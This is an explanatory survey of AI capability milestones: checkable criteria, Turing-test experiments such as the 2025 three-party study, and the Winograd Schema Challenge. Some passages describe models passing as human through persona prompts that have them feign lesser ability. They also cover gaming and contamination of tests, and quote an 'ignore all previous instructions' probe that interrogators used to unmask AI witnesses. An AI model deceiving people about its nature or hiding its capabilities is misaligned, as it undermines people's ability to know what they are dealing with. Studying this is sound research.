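# Checkable criteria for general AI capability, and why AI milestones fail

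## What an AI milestone is and what makes one checkable

An AI milestone is an achievement that its proposers believe will mark a step in the capability of artificial intelligence. Beating the world chess champion was one until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Passing a university course and making a cup of coffee are others. The most disputed milestones concern general capability, which is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't built or trained for. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine that has this ability at about the human level, though the main proposals define it differently.

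Proposals for testing machine intelligence go back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing described his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, complained that few researchers knew of any alternative to Turing's game and its offshoots, and then described nine families of tests, from text compression to batteries of IQ questions. Efimov, in *Post-turing Methodology*, a chapter from the 2020 conference on AGI, placed more than a dozen tests on a chart with two axes, verbal to non-verbal and virtual to physical. Most of the tests devised before 2008 fell in the verbal, virtual corner, where a person and a machine exchange words through a screen. Driving contests and the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, where robots responded to a simulated nuclear disaster, were in the opposite corner.

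Other surveys describe more tests. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) lists six from a single researcher, including founding a successful business and producing a better scientific theory. It also covers the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where an agent must pass any test that someone can build from a fixed stock of ingredients, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures the percentage of human jobs machines can do. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD, describes competitions in nearly every subfield of AI, from theorem proving to Angry Birds. Together, the four surveys describe well over thirty tests. None is generally accepted, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), its reply to two executives who had announced, without naming a test, that AGI had arrived.

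### Milestones and criteria

A milestone needs a criterion, the full rule for deciding whether a system has reached it. The rule specifies the tasks, conditions, scoring, pass mark and judge. A criterion is checkable when competent people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether a system had met it. They may disagree about what the result means. For example, a sceptic and an enthusiast can both accept that Deep Blue won the match but disagree about whether it could think.

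Most of the famous proposals fall short of this. McPherson found that none of the pass/fail tests he reviewed specified its environment and rules unambiguously. He also objected that such tests give no scale of measurement, which seems unfair to Nilsson's, since a percentage of jobs is a scale. Turing's game is also underspecified. According to *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014), Turing left out many of the practical details because he never meant anyone to run it. Rohrer wrote in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that AGI researchers cannot yet say how they will know that they have succeeded.

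### Four uses of a test

People put tests to four different uses, and many quarrels about milestones come from sliding between them.

A construct is an ability, such as commonsense reasoning, that a test can provide evidence of but nobody can measure directly in the way one measures a person's height (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, each a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers wanted to measure. One benchmark they examined in detail, GSM8K, uses grade-school word problems as a proxy task, a narrow task that stands in for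 a broader ability, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. A response scores if it exactly matches the right answer. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems, but asked for more care in using its scores to make claims about logical reasoning.

A test can also serve as a definition. "Intelligent" then means passing the test, and there is no hidden ability left to infer. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed roughly this when they said that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at every established and validated test of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied that a machine could earn a respectable IQ score with a bundle of special programs, such as one for number sequences and another for shape patterns, and be almost useless at anything else. This objection works only if the IQ score is taken as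 evidence of something beyond itself. Someone who strictly accepts the definition can call the bundle intelligent, but the word then gives no information about what the machine will do outside the test.

A test used as a challenge gives researchers a goal. Cohn reports five principles that the computer scientist Stuart Shieber proposed for prizes based on such challenges. Organisers should give an award only when an entry deserves it, follow the spirit of the rules over the letter, open the results to public inspection, require entries to meet an absolute standard rather than just beat other entrants, and choose a goal beyond the state of the art but not impossibly far beyond it. Shieber also asked for headroom, which means that the required score should reflect real human-level performance. For example, a speech recogniser may score within a few percentage points of people on a test and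 still fail to understand speech in arbitrary settings. In 2016 Shieber concluded that no prize for general AI could meet all his principles in the short term.

Finally, a test can be a trigger, an event that settles a forecast or bet, or brings a contract clause into force. The Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's game, had a trigger in its rules. Its founder offered $100,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a human in a test that included text, pictures and sound, and the annual competition would end once a program won that award. The exact wording of the rule matters most for a trigger. Shieber's advice to follow the spirit of the rules suits a prize committee that is free to withhold an award, but it would not work for a bet, because the losing side would appeal to the spirit.

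### The parts of a criterion

A full criterion has eight parts, including a harness and a human baseline. The harness is the software that manages a model's prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The table compares all eight parts with the kind of claim that appears in interviews and forecasts, "AI can do anything a college graduate can".

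| Part | What it settles | What the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which items the system attempts and how the organisers choose them | "Anything" might include essays, laboratory work, driving and calming an upset child |
| Conditions | Time, cost, tools and outside help | Whether the system may search the web or take a month |
| Harness | The software around the model | Who builds it, and how many attempts it allows |
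| Scoring | How a response becomes a number or a verdict | What a half-right answer is worth |
| Pass mark | The score that counts as success | Every task, nine in ten, or a good average |
| Human baseline | The people whose results set the comparison | Which graduates, in what subject, and whether anyone measured them |
| Judge | Who applies the rule and settles disputes | Everything |
| Date | When the system must pass, and which versions of system and test count | Whether one success in a laboratory is enough for "can" |

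The sentence suggests a set of tasks and a comparison group but omits the other parts, so two people could bet on it in good faith and never agree on who won.

The harness can decide the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments and must work out the goal for itself. According to figures the AGI Society collected, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a criterion had set a pass mark of 80% without specifying the harness, the model would have passed with the second harness and failed with the first.

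Human baselines are often missing too. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the articles they reviewed compared models with a human baseline. Without one, "human-level" doesn't refer to a specific score. Pass marks are easier to supply, and some proposals include one. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, listed ten tasks and wrote that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

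One way to fill in the missing parts is to borrow them from an institution. The Robot College Student test, which Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) listed among the candidates for detecting human-level AGI, requires a machine to pass university, with staff judging it exactly as they would a human student. The university supplies the tasks, the scoring, the pass mark and the judges. Somebody still has to name the university and the degree, and earning a degree doesn't show that the machine can do everything a graduate can.

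A milestone can also leave the choice of tasks to a judge. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a test in which the judge designs several days of work to do through a computer with internet access, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The test specifies conditions, a comparison group and a judge, but not the number of judges or jobs, or the margin that "as well as" allows. Ng leaves the tasks open because developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any test set fixed in advance. That concern is reasonable, but leaving the tasks open makes the test harder to check, because a lenient judge and a harsh one can set different work and reach different verdicts on the same machine.

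A private test set gives some of the same protection with less discretion. The organisers withhold the test items from the public and, as far as possible, from developers. The General Video Game Playing Competition, for example, used ten new games that only the organisers knew.

### How milestones end

Milestones end in three ways. A milestone is passed as written when a system meets the stated criterion under the stated conditions. It is gamed when a system gets the required result by means that raise its score without raising the ability the score is meant to measure. It is abandoned when people stop treating it as a target or a sign of progress, whether or not any system has met it.

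A program can game a test without breaking its rules. Scientific American called Turing's test "too easily gamed" because a program can win by being deceptive or feigning ignorance, and Ng recalls that Loebner contestants had to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges. Scores can also be inflated unintentionally by contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a system's training data. Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. More generally, Cohn observed that developers may start to optimise for any criterion as soon as it is published.

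Milestones can also be abandoned, which draws less attention. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo observed in 2020 that the Turing test had dropped out of AI researchers' everyday vocabulary, even as a landmark for the future. Benchmarks more often go out of use through saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between systems.

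The three endings can overlap, because the first concerns the rule, the second concerns the method, and the third concerns what people do afterwards. For example, the chatbot Eugene Goostman won a Turing-test contest in 2014 by posing as a thirteen-year-old boy and fooling over 30% of the judges, and critics said this showed only how easily people are fooled.

An AI system can also pass a milestone as written, without trickery, and the result can still fail as evidence of intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess under match conditions. People had cared about chess because playing it well seemed to be a sign of intelligence, but Deep Blue owed much of its success to computing power. Cohn notes that skill at one game need not imply anything about games in general, let alone about life outside them. The match showed that Deep Blue was better at chess, but not that it was intelligent. The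 Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles meant to require common sense, later had a similar problem when statistical methods did far better on it than its designers had expected.

### Three notions of generality, and a level below human

Chess was too narrow, then, but "general" has at least three meanings, and each calls for different tests.

By the first, a system is general if it can learn tasks it has never encountered. The most formal version is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which scores an agent by its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

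The second is breadth of ability. A system is general in this sense if it has many distinct abilities, each at an adequate level. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* provides a taxonomy of fourteen abilities for profiling systems in this way.

The third is that a system is general if it can do the jobs people do. OpenAI's 2018 criterion requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) lists this criterion among tests of intelligence.

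A system could satisfy one notion and fail another. For example, a machine trained separately on each occupation might do most paid work but be slow to learn anything new.

Much of the practical interest is in capability below full human level. Proto-general capability is a stated level of general capability below that of a competent human across the board. The level has to be stated because almost any system falls somewhere below that standard. Goertzel and Wigmore thought partial progress was harder to test than the final achievement, for which they saw "some fairly obvious candidates". This may be partly because tests of human-level capability can use existing human institutions, such as a degree or a job, and no institution certifies partial general intelligence.

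Some early attempts to define AI milestones used children and animals as the standard of comparison. Legg and Hutter describe an IBM project that aimed at a "toddler Turing test", which nobody had yet fully specified, and a company that aimed at the cognitive level of a small mammal but had not published its tests. According to Efimov, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed a more exact profile in 2018: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social skills of an eight-year-old. To turn this profile into a criterion, someone would still have to choose the tasks, measure how well children do them and set a pass mark.

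## Passing as human: the Turing test

A machine passes the Turing test if people who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Programmers have attempted versions of the test since the 1960s, and in 2025 two cognitive scientists reported that a language model had passed a standard version under controlled conditions. The report did little to settle whether machines can think, the question the test had replaced.

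### What Turing proposed

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In the game, an interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y. The interrogator has to say which is which, while the man tries to cause a wrong choice and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

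The test compares two error rates. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30% of games, they must also be wrong in about 30% of the games with the machine. Later experimenters mostly skipped the game between a man and a woman and used 50% as the benchmark, which is how often an interrogator would be wrong by guessing. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues recount in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that Turing described a second version in 1952. In this version, a jury questions a single contestant, and the jurors should not be experts on machines.

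The best-known figures in Turing's paper come from his forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues and *Who are you?* (2026), a study of a personalised version of the game, both treat this as a prediction about the year 2000 rather than a pass mark. People have often read it as a pass mark anyway, which has greatly affected which systems are said to have "passed".

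### The argument from conversation to intelligence

Turing didn't set out his reasoning as a list of premises, but one fair reconstruction is this:

1. Interrogators who may ask anything cannot tell the machine from a human.
2. Conversation can reach almost any field of human activity, so a machine without intelligence would give itself away somewhere.
3. People credit one another with intelligence on the evidence of what they say and do.
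4. The same evidence should count equally for a machine.
5. So people have as much reason to call the machine intelligent as they have to call one another intelligent.

The argument covers only machines that pass, since Turing allowed that a machine might think very differently from a human and lose the game for that reason. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes the test as sufficient but not necessary for intelligence.

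Experiments can test the first premise, although the result depends on who the interrogators are and how long they have. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because interrogators could ask about chess, poetry or mathematics but may not, and a machine only has to handle the questions they do ask. The third premise is hard to deny, since people decide that strangers can think without inspecting their brains.

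The philosopher Ned Block attacked the fourth in 1981 with an imaginary machine. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of different things in an hour, so programmers could in principle write out and store every possible conversation in which one side gives sensible replies. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass, but Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

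Nobody could build this machine. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so an interrogator typing four messages of a hundred characters each could send about 2^400, or 10^120, sensible combinations. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the machine need only be possible in principle. That is enough to refute anyone who *defines* intelligence as passing the test, because the machine would pass without being intelligent. It is a much weaker objection to using the test as evidence of intelligence. A real machine that passes cannot be working from a list of conversations, so it must produce its replies in some way that needs far less storage. Llama 3.1, one of the models in the 2025 experiment, has 405 billion parameters, far too few to hold such a table, though we can't infer from this how it does produce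 its replies.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued nearly the opposite, that the test is too hard. He imagined an interrogator who first surveys people with what he called subcognitive questions, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most people have an immediate reaction they cannot explain, because it comes from a lifetime of half-conscious associations between sounds, words and experiences. The interrogator then asks both players the same questions and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the survey results. French concluded that only a machine that had lived a human life could pass, and that the test therefore detects only human intelligence.

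Since Turing claimed only a sufficient condition, he could accept most of this. French's stronger claim, that a machine without a human life would always fail, looks weaker now than it did in 1990, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which contains traces of many human associations. But participants in the experiments described below asked whatever they liked and had no survey results to compare the answers with, so no one has yet tried French's version of the interrogation.

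The third objection, made by the computer scientist Hector Levesque and others, is that the test requires a machine to deceive. If the interrogator asks about its childhood, the machine has to invent one. It can also evade difficult questions with jokes, changes of subject and displays of temper, none of which need much understanding. Levesque preferred questions with definite answers, and proposed the pronoun puzzles of the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement. Turing's proposal included deception from the beginning. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of two five-digit numbers, and the respondent pauses for thirty seconds and then gives a wrong answer.

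Defenders of the test answer that most tricks work only against a hurried or inexperienced interrogator. In an hour, someone who knows how chatbots behave has time to repeat a question the program dodged, return to an earlier subject to check that the answers agree, and set a problem that can't be evaded with a joke. This is a good answer to the complaint about evasion, but it doesn't address the complaint about deception, because a machine must still invent a childhood to pass, however long the test lasts. It also changes Turing's proposal, since he preferred jurors who were not experts.

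### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program he described in 1966, showed how little a machine might need to seem human. In its best-known form, it played a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and applied a rule to turn the sentence into a reply, or used a stock phrase if it found no keyword. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The tendency to see a mind behind such simple replies is now called the ELIZA effect. It counts against the first premise, because if people are this easy to impress, their failure to spot a machine is weak evidence about the machine.

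The Loebner Prize ran every year from 1991 to 2019. Each year, the most convincing program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the silver medal, worth $25,000, required a program to fool half the judges in the three-player game. The organisers tried conversations lasting from 5 to 25 minutes. No program won the silver medal or the gold, which came with $100,000 from the founder.

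Stuart Shieber, whose later principles for AI prizes the first section described, criticised the contest in 1994. To give the programs a chance, the organisers had limited each conversation to a single topic. The first winner's topic was "whimsical conversation", so a nonsensical reply could pass for wit. Some judges also mistook a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Shieber's main objection was that the prize came too early. He compared it to a prize for human flight offered before anyone knew how to fly, which people would win by fitting better springs to their shoes. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) lists similar complaints from later critics, who said that the contest encouraged ELIZA-style gimmicks and relied on untrained judges who had to decide quickly.

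At an event in London in June 2014, on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the chatbot Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They had based the pass mark on Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, so they counted a machine that fooled over 30% of them as passing.

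The program owed much of its success to its character, Eugene, a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English. Judges could attribute bad grammar to his nationality and ignorance to his age. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the character made the judges more tolerant of the program's limited conversation. Less obviously, the announcement also lowered the standard for passing. In a three-player game, an interrogator who guesses by tossing a coin is wrong half the time, so judges who are wrong a third of the time can still tell the machine from the human fairly well.

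### The three-party experiment of 2025

Language models revived the test. In the online game "Human or Not?", about 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a program. They correctly identified programs about 60% of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then at the University of California San Diego, ran more careful tests with a single partner. People judged GPT-4 human in 54% of conversations and the newer GPT-4o in 77%. With only one partner, though, a trusting interrogator can judge everyone human, including every machine.

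Their next experiment removed that problem by restoring Turing's third player. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released as a preprint in 2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants for studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes before choosing which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained, with a median of eight messages per conversation over 4.2 minutes.

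Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and it supplied recent news and facts about the game. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The persona prompt had done best of the five tried in an exploratory study. For comparison, they also tested two weaker systems, GPT-4o with the basic prompt and an implementation of ELIZA. The table gives each system's win rate, the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

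| System | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human, over the real human witness, in nearly three games out of four, significantly more often than chance in both groups. They chose Llama with the persona about as often as the humans it played against. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell by half and Llama's by about a third, and the students could tell both models from people. Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they were not just guessing in every game.

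Whether a program passes also depends heavily on the pass mark. Under the rule that Eugene Goostman won by, GPT-4.5 and Llama would both have passed without a persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s program, would have missed by less than three points among the Prolific workers.

The interrogators' choice of topics matters for the second premise. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about feelings, opinions or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge and reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. When people explained their verdicts, they mentioned style and the flow of the conversation far more than intelligence. Verdicts that treated ignorance as a sign of humanity were among the most accurate, so the judges who suspected the Shakespeare expert in 1991 were using a cue that still works. The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre or told the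 witness to ignore all previous instructions.

A win rate of 73% is strange in a test of whether interrogators can tell a machine from a human. Rahimov and colleagues argued, about an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, that a machine should never do better than 50% and that a higher figure means something went wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that interrogators who choose the machine three times out of four are responding to a real difference between the witnesses and misidentifying which one is human.

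Computers can also find a difference. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of conversations from this experiment to automatic judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, identified the human in 89% of pairs and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. The persona barely affected GPTZero's accuracy but cut Claude's from 96% to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than the models it was judging and may have seen their output in training, which would inflate its score. Even so, the models passed only relative to human readers in a live chat, since the transcripts still contained enough information to distinguish them from people.

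### Longer and stricter tests

The five-minute limit is an obvious weakness, and Jones and Bergen ran a further study with fifteen-minute games. Another 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, exchanging nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Llama, the only language model in both studies, had won 65% of its shorter games among Prolific workers. Chance could produce a nine-point drop in samples of about 150 games. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but they still could not reliably tell the human from GPT-5 or Llama.

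Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, with three players, interrogators who were not experts, no time limit, and a game between a man and a woman as the benchmark. Of the 37 interrogators who faced GPT-4-Turbo, one was wrong. Both games took more than five minutes on average, and Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature and may reflect short time limits. In a small study by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, interrogators also identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games.

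The time limit cannot be the whole explanation, because the model differed too. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and in the San Diego experiment interrogators caught GPT-4o with the basic prompt in 79% of games within five minutes. The New Zealand study is the most faithful run of Turing's game so far. To show that time makes the difference, someone would have to repeat that study with a model and prompt that have already won the five-minute version.

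Rahimov and colleagues compared a simple test with one they called enhanced. In the simple test, people chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI. In the enhanced test, they chatted for five minutes with an AI and a human side by side. A quiz screened out inattentive players, and the tester and the human partner both received a bonus if the tester chose correctly. Against a model with a human-like persona, testers were right in 44% of the simple tests and 71% of the enhanced ones. Without the persona, the figures were 68% and 93%. Because the researchers changed the time, the format and the pay together, the effect of each change is unknown. The model was also tiny, a version of Llama with about one billion parameters, so it is not surprising that testers identified it more often under stricter conditions. The result is best read as evidence that the same machine can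 pass or fail depending on how the test is set up.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports the longest games, which took place in Finland. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, because the language has much less training data than English and its formal and everyday forms differ widely. They let the model write its own persona prompt, which answers the complaint that researchers coach the machine. Judges had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had registered in advance that the model would pass if judges did no better than chance, and it met that rule.

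This is the best evidence that a model can pass a long test, but it is weaker than the test's length suggests. The judges asked a median of five questions each, only slightly more than the four or so messages that a typical interrogator sent each witness in the five-minute games. Counting "no significant difference from chance" as a pass is also lenient with only 36 games, because the results are compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three over a longer series. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took slang and missing commas as signs of a person. They did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models.

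Other experiments changed the format further. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups where every participant judged the others, and people still sometimes took models for humans. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had participants read online group discussions and pick out the human one, and longer discussions did not make the task significantly easier. These participants only read the discussions, however, while the defence of long tests depends on how an interrogator uses the extra time to ask questions.

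### Which test was passed, and what it was worth

Jones and Bergen maintain that their result counts as passing the Turing test, and their case is better than many reactions allowed. They ran what most people regard as the standard test, with three parties, five-minute games and ordinary interrogators. They argue that the need for a persona doesn't invalidate the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model instead. Simple tricks could not have been enough either, since the machine had to seem more human than the real person in the same game. Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time has also come true, about 25 years late. Interrogators were right in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona and in about 64% without it. Anyone who had accepted in advance that passing this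 version would prove thinking now has to accept that the machine thinks or say which premise was wrong.

Whether models can pass harder versions of the test is still an open question. Jones and Bergen suggest several, including tests that last for hours, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. In their data, people who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than others, but the study did not recruit specialists. Turing's own comparison with the game between a man and a woman still needs to be run with a current model. The 2002 bet between Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil calls for two-hour interviews, and some forecasting questions use similarly demanding versions.

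Public reaction focused on the persona. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* described a model that passed by pretending to be less capable than it is, and quoted parts of the prompt that told the model to spell badly and leave out most punctuation. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who assesses manipulation risks for the EU's AI Office, thought the bar for "human" was probably lower than most people expected.

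The persona prompt, a few lines about slang and shyness, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's parameters. This is a problem for Turing's argument, because a score that can change so much while the model stays the same is a poor measure of intelligence. An even bigger problem is at the bottom of the table, where GPT-4o, which could write working computer programs, did no better than ELIZA, which could only rearrange sentences. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Across 72,191 short tests of 37 AI systems, the ability to pass as human had almost no correlation with conventional measures of performance.

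Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness. In 1950, a lack of intelligence was the main thing that would have given a machine away, so testing whether a machine seemed human was a fair test of its intelligence. Computers have since become so good at arithmetic, chess and general knowledge that being too capable gives them away, and a machine must hide some of its abilities to pass.

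## A small test for a large ability: the Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of pronoun puzzles that a machine can solve without pretending to be human. Levesque proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, because solving the puzzles seemed to require common sense. By the end of 2019 a language model had solved 90% of them. Two of the challenge's designers later concluded that the puzzles were a poor test of common sense.

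### One word that changes the answer

In the best-known puzzle, the reader is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know that an object won't fit when it is too large or its container is too small.

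A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In his 1972 example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

A program taking the test sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. If it always picks the first noun, it would give the same answer to both versions of the trophy sentence, so it has exactly a 50% chance of being right. The same is true of any rule that ignores the changed word.

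Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), objected that the Turing test rewards deception and evasion, and added that two judges could disagree about the same transcript. A choice between two fixed answers removes the need for a false identity and leaves no room for dodging. The rules for writing the sentences were meant to deal with the remaining weaknesses:

- **The sentences must be easy for people.** An untrained person ("your Aunt Edna, say") should see the answer at once. If nearly everyone agrees on the answer, grading doesn't need expert judges.
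- **There must be no grammatical cue.** The pronoun has to suit both candidates in gender and number, and the changed word makes word order useless. Rearranging the user's words, as ELIZA did, would therefore not help.
- **Word association must not give the answer away.** The designers rejected a schema about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since only women can be pregnant. They also replaced a racecar with a delivery truck in a sentence about speed, because "racecar" and "fast" so often occur together. They called a schema "Google-proof" if searching a large body of text would not reliably solve it. This rule was meant to exclude programs that, like the Loebner chatbots, gave suitable responses without understanding them.

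Levesque and colleagues claimed that a machine that answered correctly would very probably be showing behaviour that people would call thinking if a human did it. They expected success to come from programs that stored knowledge about space, time and emotions in a formal language and reasoned with it.

The rules turned out to be hard to follow. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Davis wrote most of the schemas himself, at a steady three an hour. The published collection has 150 schemas, and researchers usually report scores on a set of 273 single sentences known as WSC273. The rules were also hard to check, since whether two words "often" occur together, for instance, depends on which texts one counts.

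Some researchers expected the test to fail for a different reason. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

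### The 2016 competition

The challenge ran as a public contest only once, on 11 July 2016, at an AI conference in New York. Nuance Communications, a speech-technology company, offered $25,000 to a program that scored at least 90% in each of two rounds and came within five percentage points of human performance.

The first round used 60 pronoun problems instead of Winograd schemas, which programs would face only in the second round. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz had explained in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that schemas were too laborious to write for a regular contest. The organisers took most of the problems from books and other ordinary text. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". Unlike schemas, these problems have no twin sentence, so word order can sometimes help a program solve them.

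Four teams entered six systems. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz reported in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best system, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58%. It had scored 48% before the organisers corrected a punctuation error in the input file. Walsh (2017), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, put the score for random guessing at 45%, since some questions had more than two possible answers. Liu's system got 35 questions right, compared with an average of 27 for guessing. People had scored above 90% on the same questions.

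The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once, and no program attempted a Winograd schema there because none reached the second round. The organisers planned another contest for 2018, but it never took place. They note on their web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, that the sponsor has withdrawn and the prize no longer exists. At least one well-known forecasting question about general AI still uses the contest's 90% mark.

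### From guessing to 90% in three years

The systems that succeeded were language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. One common way to apply them is to replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compare the probabilities of the words that follow. For the trophy sentence, the program compares

log P("is too big" | "… because the trophy") with log P("is too big" | "… because the suitcase")

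and picks the candidate with the higher value. The model needs no rules about containers. It can also have extra training on similar puzzles, which researchers call fine-tuning.

The table gives scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected. WinoGrande is a larger set of puzzles that researchers released in 2019 as a harder replacement.

| System | Date | Fine-tuned on similar puzzles | WSC273 | WinoGrande |
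|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules with web searches | 2018 | No | 57.1% | – |
| Language models built by Trinh and Le | 2018 | No | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% | – |
| BERT | May 2019 | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa | November 2019 | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5 (the UNICORN system) | 2021 | Yes | – | 91.3% |

Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system, much as Hovy had predicted. Fine-tuning made a large difference, since BERT scored only 60.3% without it. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 then scored within two points of the best fine-tuned model.

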